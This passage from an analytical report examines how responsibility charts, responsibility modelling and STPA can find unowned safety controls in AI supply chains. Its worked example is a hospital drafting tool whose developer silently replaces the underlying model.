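The comparison is an unowned control gap, even though every row offers at least a way to assign it. Every duty to repeat it depends on knowing that the model has changed, and that knowledge starts with the developer. An analyst who looked only for a named party, without also asking the question about information, would mark the comparison as owned.

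A contract could give the two companies the information and authority that the general texts leave out. The integrator could buy a dated version of the model and have the developer promise to give notice before retiring it. The hospital could agree to supply charts for the comparison, and the integrator could agree not to switch models until the hospital has accepted the results. This arrangement depends on whether the developer offers such a promise to a customer of the integrator's size.

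### Changes, logs and combinations that stay unassigned

Legal thresholds are one reason a control can be left without an owner. The AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Only a substantial modification calls for a new formal assessment. But somebody has to compare the summaries with the charts to find out whether the new model has affected the summaries' accuracy, and nobody is performing that control. The general duty to keep accuracy consistent still applies to smaller changes, but it does not fix when to test. Article 25 also does not settle whether a developer that replaces the model underneath another company's product has itself modified that product.

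Other duties cover only what a party controls. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems must keep automatic logs only to the extent that they control them. Schnurr points out that when a system calls a model over the internet, the system's provider typically has no access to the logs at the model's end. Both companies could therefore comply fully and still lack the records that would show when the summaries began to change.

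Reed and colleagues add that a duty to act on knowledge can discourage people from acquiring it. An organisation that monitors closely produces evidence that it must act on and that regulators can use against it, while one that monitors little can plausibly plead ignorance. If the hospital repeats the comparison and finds omissions, Article 26 would oblige it to suspend the tool, but if it never checks, it may never have the "reason" that triggers this duty.

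Risks that arise from combining components are even harder to assign, because written agreements usually cover one supplier at a time. Schnurr describes a financial adviser made of several AI agents that analyse data, plan and execute trades, and evaluate risk. The system may also call a web search service while running, and the search company may not know that it has become a supplier to a high-risk system. The provider can hardly sign a written agreement with every service its agents might call.

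Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, observe that current protocols can establish that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They designed a registry system to address this, and list testing it in practice among the open questions.

### One duty holder or several?

Reed and colleagues argue that regulation that looks only at the organisation using an AI system makes it liable for risks it can neither understand nor control. They consider private contracts an unreliable remedy, because suppliers want to keep information confidential and customers have to know what to ask for. They propose that regulators also consider everyone who helped to create or increase a risk, and allocate responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

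They would still keep the organisation that uses the system as the primary duty holder, because it governs the setting in which the AI acts. This makes practical sense because a regulator knows whom to approach and the organisation can't blame its software. The Dutch tax authority tried to do that after an automated scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected of fraud, but the country's data protection authority rejected the defence. Dividing the main duty among five companies would also risk recreating the "shared" cells that make some responsibility charts so hard to use.

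Schnurr is more worried about duties spreading too far. If every distant supplier had to support high-risk uses, rules meant for those uses would become general rules for digital services, and some suppliers might refuse to serve fields such as medicine. Schnurr would therefore apply Article 25's duty to make written agreements only to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, and would let suppliers rule out high-risk uses. Information would pass down the chain from one contract to the next.

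That is workable where each company knows what its customer is building. The developer in the hospital example sells access on standard terms, perhaps without knowing that a hospital is involved, and might fall outside the duty. A chain of contracts also delivers notice only if every contract in it has the clause, and Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25 is largely silent on the links further up. (Microsoft funded the paper by Reed and colleagues and was among the companies that supported the series in which Schnurr's appeared. Both say their views are their own.)

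Reed and colleagues themselves describe problems with extending regulation upstream. Foreign governments may object to another country regulating their companies, national rules may contradict one another, and regulators may lack the expertise to analyse what suppliers report. Since 2025, the UK has had a scheme for suppliers whose failure could threaten its financial system, with annual self-assessments and tests of emergency scenarios. A scheme like this targets large disruptions and would probably miss a model that keeps running but leaves out changes to medicines.

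A more modest rule in British finance looks closer to what the hospital needs. The Financial Conduct Authority requires firms that outsource work to ensure that their suppliers disclose "any development that may have a material impact" on the suppliers' ability to do it well. According to Reed and colleagues, this gave suppliers a reason to offer special terms to financial firms. A similar rule for healthcare would leave the primary duty with the hospital but give integrators, and the developers that supply them, a reason to accept a clause on model changes. A large developer is unlikely to accept that clause for a single hospital, but a rule that bound every hospital might make it a normal condition of sale.

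## How does responsibility modelling find duties that are missing or cannot be carried out?

A contract or a chart can give the hospital a duty that it has no way of carrying out. In responsibility modelling, an analyst looks for this problem by drawing a diagram that links each duty to the party that holds it and to whatever that party needs, such as a list, a machine or a notice from a supplier. The diagram shows which duties have no owner and which ones the owner cannot carry out because it lacks something it needs.

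In *Responsibility Modelling*, Lock, Sommerville and Storer trace the method to ORDIT, a notation from 1993. They and other researchers at British universities later applied the method to elections, flood plans and cloud computing. They define a responsibility as a duty to achieve, maintain or avoid some state, within the norms of an organisation and the society around it. Because the definition includes norms, a party can do its duty and still fail to produce the intended result. For example, a doctor who follows the correct procedures may have met the duty of care even though the patient dies.

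### Doing the work and answering for it

Sommerville's *Models for Responsibility Assignment* distinguishes *causal responsibility*, the job of making something happen or preventing it, from *consequential responsibility*, which means taking the blame or credit for the result. A party with consequential responsibility can hand the work to somebody else, or to software. Nobody can sensibly blame software, so the consequential responsibility stays with a person, role or organisation.

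This resembles the R and the A of a RACI chart, but Sommerville also breaks each consequential responsibility into parts that someone can check. "The security officer is responsible for building security" is too vague, so the analyst restates it as goals, such as keeping unauthorised people out of controlled areas. Each goal needs evidence that it has been met, such as entry logs, and each process that produces the evidence needs a holder.

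In the discharge-summary example, the goal is that no patient goes home with a signed summary that omits a medication change. The evidence is the pre-launch comparison between drafts and charts. Anyone who sees the date of that comparison next to the goal has reason to ask whether the result still holds, even if nobody has mentioned model updates.

### Six weaknesses, and two problems of authority

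Sommerville lists six ways a duty can go undone. The examples in this table are about an invented bank chatbot that runs on another company's model.

| Weakness | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unassigned | Nobody has the duty | Nobody has the job of switching the chatbot off if it starts giving wrong answers at night |
| Duplicated | Several parties each believe they hold it | The bank and its supplier both update the interest rates that the chatbot quotes, from different sources |
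| Uncommunicated | The holder doesn't know about it | The contract has the complaints team review a weekly sample of conversations, but nobody tells the team |
| Misassigned | The holder lacks the skill or resources | The model's developer must check answers against the bank's fee rules, which it has never seen |
| Overloaded | The holder has too many duties to do them all properly | One employee reviews every flagged conversation, and the number triples |
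| Fragile | Nobody can stand in for the holder | Only one engineer can reverse an update, and that engineer is on holiday |

Unassigned duties are most common where designers considered only normal operation. An analyst should therefore check who holds each duty when something goes wrong, as well as when everything is working. A misassigned duty is harder to see on a diagram, but the holder may say that they lack the skill or resources for it. Sommerville suggests combining the separate diagrams to check whether anyone has too much to do.

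Adding a second holder fixes a fragile duty, and it need not break the RACI rule of one accountable party. Sommerville's diagrams mark who normally does the work and who takes over in exceptional cases, while one party can remain accountable for the result.

A holder may also lack authority over the people whose help it needs. Sommerville gives an example based on observations in a hospital. A bed manager was responsible for finding beds, an admissions secretary allocated them from a database, and ward nurses updated the database when patients left. The database was rarely accurate because nurses put patient care before data entry, and sometimes deliberately delayed an update to save a bed for a patient whose operation the hospital might otherwise cancel. The manager with authority over bed allocation could not order the nurses to stop, because they reported to a nursing director.

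A chart drawn from the hospital's written procedures would have shown the database updates as a duty with an owner. Sommerville recommends comparing who has authority over each duty with who manages the people responsible for it, and asking about every mismatch. The nurses' situation is also an example of *conflicting authorities*, where a person's manager and the authority for a task want different things. A mismatch is not always a fault, and even the hospital's administrators recognised that it was often best to let clinical judgement override the database.

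Separate companies have no common line of management to compare. Sommerville warns that a contract between organisations often does not define how they share a duty, and that the division "may be entirely implicit". Going to court may be the only way to settle the division, and organisations normally do that only after a failure.

### Guidewords and a flood

A diagram of duties doesn't show what could go wrong with them, so the researchers borrowed guidewords from HAZOP, a review method from the chemical industry. The analyst takes each item in the model and asks what would happen if it were late, missing or wrong.

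*Responsibility Modelling for Civil Emergency Planning* (Sommerville, Storer and Lock, 2008) applies four guidewords (never, late, early and inaccurate) to the information that agencies needed when floods hit the English city of Carlisle in January 2005. The police asked the local ambulance service to help move people from rendezvous points to reception centres. The ambulance service had the duty and the vehicles, but some rendezvous points had changed, and it received requests to go to addresses it could not reach. In the model, more than one duty depends on the list of rendezvous points. When duties share information like this, Sommerville and colleagues recommend asking how each duty holder gets the information and how changes reach them.

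The same questions apply to a language model that several companies rely on. The analysts already knew from the debriefing report that the rendezvous points had caused trouble. Their second finding is better evidence because it concerned a plan the county revised after the floods. The revised plan called for somebody to collect information about evacuees, and the diagram showed at once that no agency had this duty. Sommerville and colleagues worked only from documents and call the analysis illustrative. They do not claim the weakness remained in practice, and the agencies may have had an informal arrangement.

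*Responsibility Modelling for Risk Analysis* (Lock, Storer and Sommerville, 2009) builds a fuller procedure around six guidewords: early, late, never, incapable, insufficient and impaired. For each problem that a guideword suggests, the analyst records the conditions, the likelihood and severity, the consequences and a recommended action. The analyst also applies the guidewords to the links in the diagram, not just the items. A worker is not to blame if equipment arrives too late, but may be to blame for having the equipment and using it too late. Similarly, a hospital that receives notice of a model change late has a different problem from one that leaves the notice unread.

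Lock and colleagues studied the 2007 Scottish elections, which used machines to count paper ballots for the first time. Party officials had traditionally kept their own tallies as a check against corruption, and usually came within 5 to 10% of the result. The machines scanned ballots too fast for officials to keep tallies. Staff also settled unclear ballots on screen in about two seconds each, so officials often had no time to object. The officials still had a duty to watch the count, but automation had made it impossible to perform. The same could happen to a clinician who signs AI-written drafts if the number of drafts grows. Lock and colleagues believe a model would have revealed many of the problems beforehand, but they built theirs after observing the election.

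Neither set of guidewords covers a supplier that permanently changes what it supplies. Greenwood and Sommerville (2011) added the guideword "changes" for this in *Responsibility Modelling for the Sociotechnical Risk Analysis of Coalitions of Systems*. They studied a company of about 30 people that was considering moving an oil and gas client's monitoring system from its own data centre to Amazon's cloud. After the move, the support manager would still have to resolve customers' problems promptly, but would depend on Amazon's staff and equipment to do it.

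The analysis found 14 risks. One was that Amazon might withdraw a service that the company had already sold to customers, and the recommended actions included a plan for moving to another provider. The analysts interviewed six employees but did not have permission to speak to suppliers or customers, so they could learn what the company expected of Amazon but not whether Amazon had the same understanding.

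### The extension to AI

In *What's my role?* (2024), Ryan, Porter and colleagues adapted the method for AI systems whose failure can injure people. Every statement in their models has the form "Actor is responsible for Occurrence". The actor is a person, an institution or an AI system, and the occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission.

The word "responsible" always refers to a specific type of responsibility. *Role responsibility* covers tasks, legal duties and moral obligations. *Causal responsibility* means being a cause of what happened. *Legal liability* can mean paying compensation or facing punishment, and *moral responsibility* means deserving blame or praise. An AI system can have a task or be a cause, but it cannot be liable or blameworthy. Sommerville uses "causal responsibility" slightly differently, for something closer to what Ryan and colleagues call a task.

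The diagram's other four relations are *uses*, *subordinate to*, *acts as* and *association*. An actor *uses* an occurrence or a resource, is *subordinate to* another actor, or *acts as* another actor. An *association* covers anything else. The "uses" relation matters most for a supply chain, because the analyst can follow it from poor work at one company to the person at another who relies on the result.

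A team with the relevant expertise, such as clinicians, engineers and lawyers, builds the model in this order:

1. List the people, institutions and AI systems involved in developing and operating the system.
2. List the tasks, information and legal duties involved in using it.
3. Work back to the development tasks and resources that these depend on.
4. Label the relations between all these elements and draw the diagram.
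5. Apply guidewords to each element, judge how each problem would affect safety, and add or reassign duties.

The seven guidewords for occurrences are "insufficient or partial"; "misassigned"; "overloaded"; "duplicated or conflicting"; "missing"; "early, late or out of order"; and "incorrect". For technical problems with resources, Ryan and colleagues use established HAZOP guidewords. They tried the method on a crash whose outcome they knew, in which an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and on a medical tool they were still developing.

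### The diabetes risk predictor

The medical tool predicts whether a patient with type II diabetes has a high or low risk of developing a related condition, or of an event such as a heart attack, within six months. It also shows which of the patient's data, such as body mass index, most influenced the prediction. The clinician sees both during a consultation and may disregard them.

The first model covered development as well as use. Clinics had contributed to the training database over many years, through staff whom nobody could now identify. Suppliers had written the software tools, and the AI developer had trained and tested the predictor. The model also included two public bodies, one that approves safety assessments of medical devices and one whose clinical guidelines helped to define high and low risk. One element, "AI development good practice", had no actor because there was no established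 guidance for AI in medical devices.

Ryan and colleagues then applied the guidewords. The table condenses the part of the analysis that they published.

| Activity | Problem found | Duties and precautions added |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers write the software tools | Nobody knows the tools' quality, and bugs could distort predictions | Assess the tools for possible problems |
| Clinics maintain the patient database | Missing values and uneven coverage make predictions worse for some patients | Assess the quality of the training data and compensate where possible |
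| The developer trains and tests the predictor | Predictions are inconsistent or wrong, or are right but conflict with the clinician's view | Use the explanations, follow patients' progress over time, put clinical expertise first |
| The clinician decides on treatment | A wrong prediction leads to the wrong treatment | Discuss the case with the patient, use the explanations, put clinical expertise first |
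| The predictor explains its output | The explanation adds little insight | Discuss the case with the patient, put clinical expertise first |

The two assessments are useful additions. The developer can check and process the training data before using it, which is better than leaving clinicians to discover its faults in individual cases. Assessing the software tools is harder because the developer may have no access to their source code, and patients' data vary too much for anyone to test the finished predictor completely.

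The analysis also showed that many of the precautions it proposed fall to the clinician, which could lengthen consultations and overload the person the tool is meant to help. Ryan and colleagues worry that the clinician will become a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for faults that others introduced. An ordinary list of precautions might never have revealed this burden, because each item looks reasonable on its own.

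The table also has weak points. Explanations are supposed to protect against bad predictions, but according to the last row they may add little. The published table also doesn't show who carries out each new precaution. Following patients over time could be a large and expensive task, and it needs a named holder as much as the original duties did. The simplest remedy is to apply the guidewords again to every duty the first round adds.

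### The discharge summary, one guideword at a time

The hospital and its suppliers could start with the duties in their RACI chart, add the information and resources each duty needs, and then try the seven guidewords.

| Guideword | Applied to | Problem it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient or partial | Clinicians' review of drafts | Readers can check what a draft contains but easily miss what it omits |
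| Misassigned | A check for omissions by the developer | The developer has no patient charts |
| Overloaded | Clinicians | They treat patients, correct drafts and report errors in the same few minutes |
| Duplicated or conflicting | Tidying the medication list | The records-system supplier and the integrator both remove repeated entries, under different rules, and a new dose disappears as a "repeat" |
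| Missing | Notice of a new model | The developer sends none |
| Early, late or out of order | Comparison of drafts with charts | It took place before the current model arrived, so it tested a different one |
| Incorrect | The medication list passed to the tool | It dates from the day before discharge |

In the RACI exercise, the repeat comparison came up only when somebody thought of adding a row for it. Here the guideword "early, late or out of order", applied to the comparison already in the chart, can lead the team to the repeat, but they still have to realise that the developer can replace the model. Applying Greenwood and Sommerville's "changes" to the model itself raises that possibility directly, so it would be sensible to add "changes" as an eighth guideword.

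Once the repeat comparison is in the diagram, the team can use standard questions from the handbook guide by Lock and colleagues to check what information the duty requires, where it comes from, by what channel it arrives, and what happens if it is late or wrong. The comparison requires charts from the hospital, new drafts from the integrator and news of the change from the developer, but no channel carries that news to the hospital.

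### How much the diagram can reveal

Responsibility modelling comes close to testing all four conditions of ownership. The models show duty as a line from a party to the duty, authority as Sommerville's authority links, and information and means as resources. But the line, like an A on a RACI chart, proves little unless the party has agreed to it.

Sommerville also admits that people may forget some of their responsibilities or find them hard to describe when asked. Long observation on site, as in the study of bed management, works best but costs too much for most projects. Many organisations may prefer not to record who takes the blame, and companies that might sue each other are likely to be even more reluctant.

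*Formalised responsibility modelling for automated socio-technical systems analysis* (Simpson, 2017) comes closest to an outside check of the method. Simpson wrote software that searches a responsibility model for weaknesses, and tried it on the 2006 emergency plan for the area around the Hunterston nuclear power stations in Scotland, a document of more than 100 pages. The software found two duties at the centres for evacuees that no one held: disposing of contaminated clothing, and providing showers and clean clothes. It also identified the site's emergency controller as a critical point, because only the controller or a deputy could declare the emergency that activated the plan. While building the model, Simpson noticed that the plan's distribution list omitted the Ministry of Defence, which was expected to help monitor radiation.

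Simpson then looked at the 2015 version. The planners had removed the ministry and added neighbouring councils and health boards to the distribution list, but most of the weaknesses remained, including the reliance on the controller. The corrections suggest some of the findings were real problems. The rest may be problems that nine years of ordinary review missed or that the planners considered unimportant.

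Two emergency exercises could not settle the matter, because neither tested the evacuation centres or made the controller unavailable. The main problem in the exercises was communication. Agencies in the same control room passed messages on carbon paper, and the police moved traffic checkpoints without adequately informing the others. The plan contained little detail about how agencies would pass messages, so a model built from it could not reveal much about this weakness.

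Different analysts may also find different gaps. Simpson gave seven postgraduate students the same three-page description of a system for scheduling meetings. One drew a model with seven elements and another drew one with more than 50. An analyst with the smaller model would have far fewer places to look for problems using the guidewords. The students were new to the method and had only a short tutorial, so experienced analysts would probably differ less.

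There is less evidence for the AI version of responsibility modelling. Ryan and colleagues report that the diabetes study uncovered missing roles and tasks, and cite review by experts and peers as partial validation. They did not measure what share of the gaps they had found, or compare their results with those of another team or method. They suggest that if the predictor is involved in an accident, the model should be checked to see whether it had identified the relevant problems.

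Guidewords can lead from one duty to another, as they did from the first comparison to the repeat, but they always start from something already in the model. In the rented flat, an analyst might list the boiler service and the alarm test, try every guideword on both, and never think of the new extractor fan.

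## How does STPA find a control that nobody exercises?

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from a hazard and works back to the actions that could cause it. An analyst would find the extractor fan in the rented flat this way. In the discharge-summary example, the analyst works back from a faulty summary and finds that nobody compares the summaries with patients' charts, provided the analysis includes the developer who replaces the model.

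### Accidents without a broken part

STPA rests on a theory of accidents called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson proposed STAMP in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) as an alternative to explaining accidents as chains of events. A chain usually begins with a broken part or a human error, so engineers try to interrupt it with stronger parts or backups. Leveson argues that this approach misses accidents in which every part does what its designers intended.

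In one of her examples, a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a chemical reactor in England and the flow of cooling water. Its programmers had been told that if any fault occurred, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. One day a sensor signalled low oil in a gearbox just after the computer had added catalyst and begun to increase the water. The computer sounded the alarm and held the water at its low rate. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air, although the computer and every other component had worked as specified.

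In STAMP, accidents happen because nothing enforced a *safety constraint*, a condition that must hold to keep the system out of a hazard. For the reactor, the constraint was that water must be flowing whenever catalyst starts to flow. The software should always have opened the water valve first, but the programmers' instructions didn't include that rule.

The hospital example has no broken part either. The new model passes the developer's tests, the integrator's software runs, and clinicians sign the drafts. But when the model changed, the test of its drafts stayed the same. Leveson calls a change in one part of a system without the necessary changes in other parts *asynchronous evolution*, a term borrowed from Jacques Leplat, who studied industrial accidents. For example, the Ariane 5 rocket flew a different path from Ariane 4 but kept the older rocket's inertial reference software. Doctors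 also began implanting pacemakers in children, although the original safety analysis assumed adults who would lie quietly while a doctor programmed the device.

### Ashby's four conditions for control

A *controller* in STAMP is a person, organisation or device that acts on something to keep it within limits. Leveson takes four conditions for control from W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics:

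- **Goal.** The controller has something to achieve or maintain.
- **Action.** It can affect the state of the system.
- **Model.** It has some representation of how the system works and what state it is in.
- **Observability.** It can find out the system's actual state.

A thermostat meets all four. It has a target temperature, a switch for the heating, a very simple model in which heating makes the room warmer, and a thermometer.

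These conditions overlap with the four for owning a control. A duty gives a party its goal, and authority and means together let it act. Information covers both observability and the party's model of the system, which are worth checking separately. For example, a hospital could receive notice that its supplier has updated an AI tool and still do nothing because its staff believe that updates only make a tool better.

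Feedback also has to measure the right thing. In several major accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators commanded a valve to move and a display indicated that it had when it had not, because the display detected only that power was reaching the valve. The integrator's feedback has a similar weakness, because drafts that keep arriving in the right format show that the model is running, but not that the drafts are complete.

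We can use the conditions to test whether any party in the hospital example could currently take on the repeat comparison. The records-system supplier is not a serious candidate because it checks only the format of data.

| Party | Goal | Action | Model | Observability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Good results on general tests | Can hold back a release, but has no charts | Doesn't know what a discharge summary must contain | Knows when the model changes |
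| Integrator | A working product; leaves this check to the developer | Can produce new drafts, but needs the hospital's charts | Assumes the same model name means the same behaviour | Gets complaints, but no notice of a new model |
| Hospital | Safe discharges; leaves this check to the integrator | Has charts and can stop using the tool | Assumes the test before launch still holds | Has signed summaries, but no notice of a new model |
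| Clinicians | A correct summary for each patient | Can correct a draft or refuse to sign it | Expect drafts to be as reliable as before | See one patient at a time, so may miss a trend |

Nobody meets all four conditions. The hospital is probably closest, since it already has the charts and the power to stop using the tool. It would still have to accept the duty, understand that a new model makes the old test out of date, and find out when the model changes.

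### Where two controllers meet

According to Leplat, accidents are most likely where the areas of two controllers meet or overlap. In a boundary area, each controller runs its own process and it is unclear who controls what lies between them. In an overlap area, both act on the same process.

Leveson describes a boundary problem at a steelworks. A signal that was supposed to show transport workers the state of the blast furnace stopped working, and the furnace and transport departments each waited for the other to repair it. Faverge suggested that such problems grow with the number of management levels between the workers and their first common manager. Separate companies have no common manager.

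The loss of a Milstar satellite is even closer to the hospital's problem. The launch vehicle's software relied on a data tape that contained errors. Investigators found that nobody had tested the software with the actual tape, because everyone assumed someone else was doing so.

In 1994, American fighters mistakenly shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing the people aboard. An overlap in responsibilities contributed to the deaths. A surveillance officer believed the job stopped at the 36th parallel and did not include flights to the north of it. The controller who handled those northern flights thought the officer was tracking them too.

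Leplat found that 67% of the steel industry's technical incidents with material damage occurred in areas where groups worked together, even though these were a small share of all work areas. This is a good reason to look first at the points where companies' areas meet, but figures from one industry can't show how common such problems are in AI.

### Step 1: losses, hazards and the boundary

STPA applies this theory in four steps. In the first, analysts list the losses and hazards. Leveson and Thomas advise listing only about seven to ten hazards so that reviewers can see what is missing. The analysts then invert each hazard to get a safety constraint. For the hospital's hazard, the constraint is that every signed summary must include all medication changes.

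Leveson and Thomas also use constraints to specify what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway. Here, somebody must detect the omission and correct the summary before the family doctor prescribes from it.

That second constraint reveals another gap. Suppose the hospital discovers in June that drafts have been omitting medication changes since April. Somebody has to trace the patients who went home in the meantime and warn their doctors, but none of the five parties has this job. The RACI chart had no row for it, and none of the guidewords led to it, because both exercises focused on producing a correct summary.

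The analysts must also decide where the system ends. Leveson and Thomas recommend including the parts that the system's designers have some control over. That is sensible for an aircraft manufacturer, but a hospital that followed the advice on its own might leave out the developer, which it has almost no control over. To find gaps between organisations, the analysts need to include everything that any of those organisations controls.

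### Step 2: the control structure

The second step is to draw a *control structure*, a diagram of who controls what. Controllers go above the things they control, with arrows pointing down for control actions and up for feedback. An arrow means that the design includes a channel for the action or feedback, not that anyone will use the channel or obey what comes through it.

In the hospital's diagram, the patient's summary is at the bottom, with the clinicians above it and the hospital above them. The drafting tool feeds text to the clinicians. The integrator is above the tool, the developer is above the model inside it, and the records-system supplier is above the flow of notes and medication lists into the tool. The diagram has seven control actions before anybody looks for gaps.

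| Controller | Control action | Feedback to the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Release a new model | Its own general tests |
| Integrator | Change the drafting tool | Sample drafts and complaints |
| Records-system supplier | Choose which notes and lists reach the tool | Whether data arrive in the right format |
| Hospital | Approve the tool for use | The comparison before launch |
| Hospital | Set rules for reviewing drafts | Signed summaries |
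| Clinicians | Correct a draft | The patient's chart |
| Clinicians | Sign a summary | The patient's chart and the corrected draft |

Leveson and Thomas note that simply drawing the diagram can make some flaws "painfully obvious". A controller may lack the feedback it needs to choose a safe action, or feedback may go to someone who can't act on it. The hospital's diagram is missing the same two channels as its RACI chart, one for news of a release and one for reports from the wards to the developer.

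Analysts can also work out what feedback each controller needs. They start with a responsibility, ask what the controller must know to carry it out, and then ask what would provide that knowledge. In Leveson and Thomas's example, an aircraft's automatic brake controller must pulse the brakes in a skid, so it has to detect skids, which it can do from wheel-speed readings. The hospital is responsible for approving only a tool it has good reason to trust, so it must know whether the model in use is the one it tested, but nothing provides that knowledge.

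Deciding which arrows show control can be difficult. Leveson and Thomas connect control with goals and authority, so prompting another party to respond is not enough. A complaint from the hospital to the integrator is feedback, even if the integrator acts on it. Leveson and Thomas add that confusing control with feedback rarely affects the results, because a later step also examines missing and late feedback. The mistake matters more when identifying who owns a control, because drawing a complaint as a control action would suggest that the hospital has authority over the integrator, which it may not have.

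### Step 3: four questions for each action

An *unsafe control action* is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context and under the worst conditions. The analysts look for these by asking how each action in the diagram could be unsafe in four ways:

1. The controller doesn't provide it.
2. The controller provides it when it shouldn't, or provides too much or too little.
3. The controller provides it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
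4. It stops too soon or goes on too long.

Seven actions and four types give 28 prompts. A few don't apply because the fourth type covers only actions that last for some time, and a signature doesn't. Leveson and Thomas write each result as a sentence that names the controller, the type of problem, the action, the context and the resulting hazard. The context is essential because engineers would leave an action out of the design if it were always unsafe.

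Two of the hospital's 28 prompts lead directly to the model change:

- The developer releases a new model when it omits more medication changes than the old one.
- The hospital continues to approve the tool after the developer has replaced the model that the hospital tested.

The second result comes from asking whether an action could go on too long. The approval stays in force until somebody withdraws it, so the analysts have to ask what would make it out of date. This result would be easy to miss, because people tend to think of approval as something that happens once.

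Both results belong in the analysis even though clinicians review each draft. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to record an unsafe action even if a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may not work in the worst case. Their advice is especially relevant here because reviewers easily miss omissions.

Leveson and Thomas describe the four types as provably complete, meaning an action can't be unsafe in any other way. However, the diagram can still omit necessary actions. None of the 28 prompts covers repeating the comparison with charts, because nobody has that job and it isn't in the diagram.

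The analysts identify the comparison by asking what would prevent the two unsafe actions above. Somebody would have to compare the new model's drafts with patients' charts before the hospital relied on the drafts, so the analysts add "repeat the comparison" to the diagram. They also add "trace and correct faulty summaries", which came from the second constraint in step 1. The diagram now has nine actions and 36 prompts.

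When the analysts apply the first type to the new action, they get "____ does not repeat the comparison after a model change". The blank is for a controller's name, and there is none to put there, so they have found a control that nobody exercises.

### Step 4: why the comparison might still not happen

Suppose the parties agree to write "the hospital" in the blank. That would fill the row in a RACI chart, but in step 4 of STPA, the analysts ask why the hospital might still not repeat the comparison.

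*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) sorts the possible causes into four groups by where in the control loop the problem arises.

| Where the problem arises | General pattern | Example for the repeat comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's behaviour | The controller has the right information but doesn't act | The hospital hears about the new model, but its rules require tests only before a purchase |
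| Feedback | The situation changes and the controller's information doesn't show it | The developer replaces the model and keeps its name and output format |
| Delivery of the action | The controller acts, but the action doesn't arrive | The hospital asks for new drafts to compare, but its email goes to someone who has left the integrator |
| Controlled process | The action arrives, but the process doesn't respond properly | The integrator supplies drafts from a test system that still runs the old model |

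The feedback row describes the hospital's actual position, so a duty on its own would not have closed the gap.

Thomas illustrates the feedback family with the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost during its descent to Mars. Sensors in its feet detected landing by vibration. When the legs unfolded, they shook enough to set off the sensors, and the computer shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The sensors had worked as designed. Thomas recommends asking experts what could produce the same reading when the craft hasn't landed. The hospital could likewise ask what would make the tool look unchanged when the model is new, and the answer is a replacement with the same name and format.

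Leveson and Thomas require analysts to explain why feedback is missing, because the reason determines the remedy. If the developer had emailed the integrator and nobody passed the message on, the integrator could fix the problem by requiring that such messages be forwarded. In the example, no channel exists, so somebody has to create one.

The hospital could also create its own channel by comparing 20 drafts with charts every month, whether or not anyone announces a new model. Thomas suggests a similar check for the lander, which could have used its radar altimeter as a second source of information. The monthly comparison would need no promise from the developer, but it would be slower than advance notice. If the developer replaced the model the day after a comparison, patients could go home with faulty summaries for nearly a month. The comparison is therefore a useful backup, but the hospital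 should still try to get notice of changes.

Thomas reports that in every application so far, including nuclear plants, aircraft and software at Google, sorting causes this way has uncovered critical scenarios that people had overlooked. This is encouraging, but Thomas developed the procedure and doesn't report how many scenarios it missed. Thomas says that it has more rules than the older version of step 4 and takes longer to teach, and that it is unclear whether it takes longer to carry out.

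### What the search depends on

The analysis found the missing comparison because the developer was in the diagram, so the analysts had to consider the model being replaced. If the hospital had left the developer out, the analysis would have lost "release a new model" and its four prompts. The remaining 24 prompts would still have included the one about approval going on too long, and Leveson and Thomas list changes over time among the causes to consider in step 4. Either could have led the analysts to the missing comparison, but only if one of them knew that suppliers replace models.

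Leveson's general diagram of a control structure puts development and operation side by side, with information passing in both directions. Manufacturers need to tell customers what conditions of use their safety analysis assumed, and customers need to report how the system performs. The hospital's supply chain lacks both channels. The hospital's analysts can include the developer in their diagram even if the developer won't take part, but they will then have to guess some of the arrows.

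As with the RACI chart, the analysts need to ask each party separately who performs each action. An analyst who fills in the blank alone could write in a name and miss that nobody performs the action.

Leveson and Thomas tell reviewers to check responsibilities for gaps and conflicts. They also warn that two controllers working in parallel may each make assumptions about what the other is doing. But in their main example, aircraft braking, system engineers can assign each responsibility to the crew or a computer, while nobody has that power over the hospital's supply chain.

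### STPA applied to AI systems

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried STPA on three AI systems. One warns clinicians of possible sepsis in premature babies, another sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, and the third is a group of text-to-image tools that artists use for storyboards. For each case they drew three control structures, covering separate stages such as data preparation, model development and use. They gathered information from publications and from people involved in the work, including through eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants for the image case.

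A common finding was missing feedback between teams. Model developers often used data that another group had collected at another time, and they had no channel back to that group. In the image case, a responsible-AI analyst sent safety requirements for the training data to a product manager, who passed them to a data scientist. The data scientist sent nothing back, so the analyst could not tell whether the data met the requirements. As in the hospital case, somebody had set a requirement with no way to learn whether others had met it.

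The controllers in these diagrams included devices, individuals and teams, some of whom would work for different organisations, but Rismani and colleagues did not explicitly include governance within or between organisations in their system boundaries. Separate diagrams for development and use would also make it easy to miss a problem like the hospital's, where an action in the development stage makes a test in the use stage out of date. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that describing every relationship as control and feedback leaves out some of how people work together, and that the results depend on the analysts' choices. Their study shows that people can apply STPA to AI systems, but it does not show how many of the important gaps STPA finds.

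STPA also takes a lot of work. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI language model, to reduce that work. Their example was an app that recommends hiking trails, built on ChatGPT and an outside supplier's trail information. With the model's help, they identified 20 kinds of stakeholder, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.

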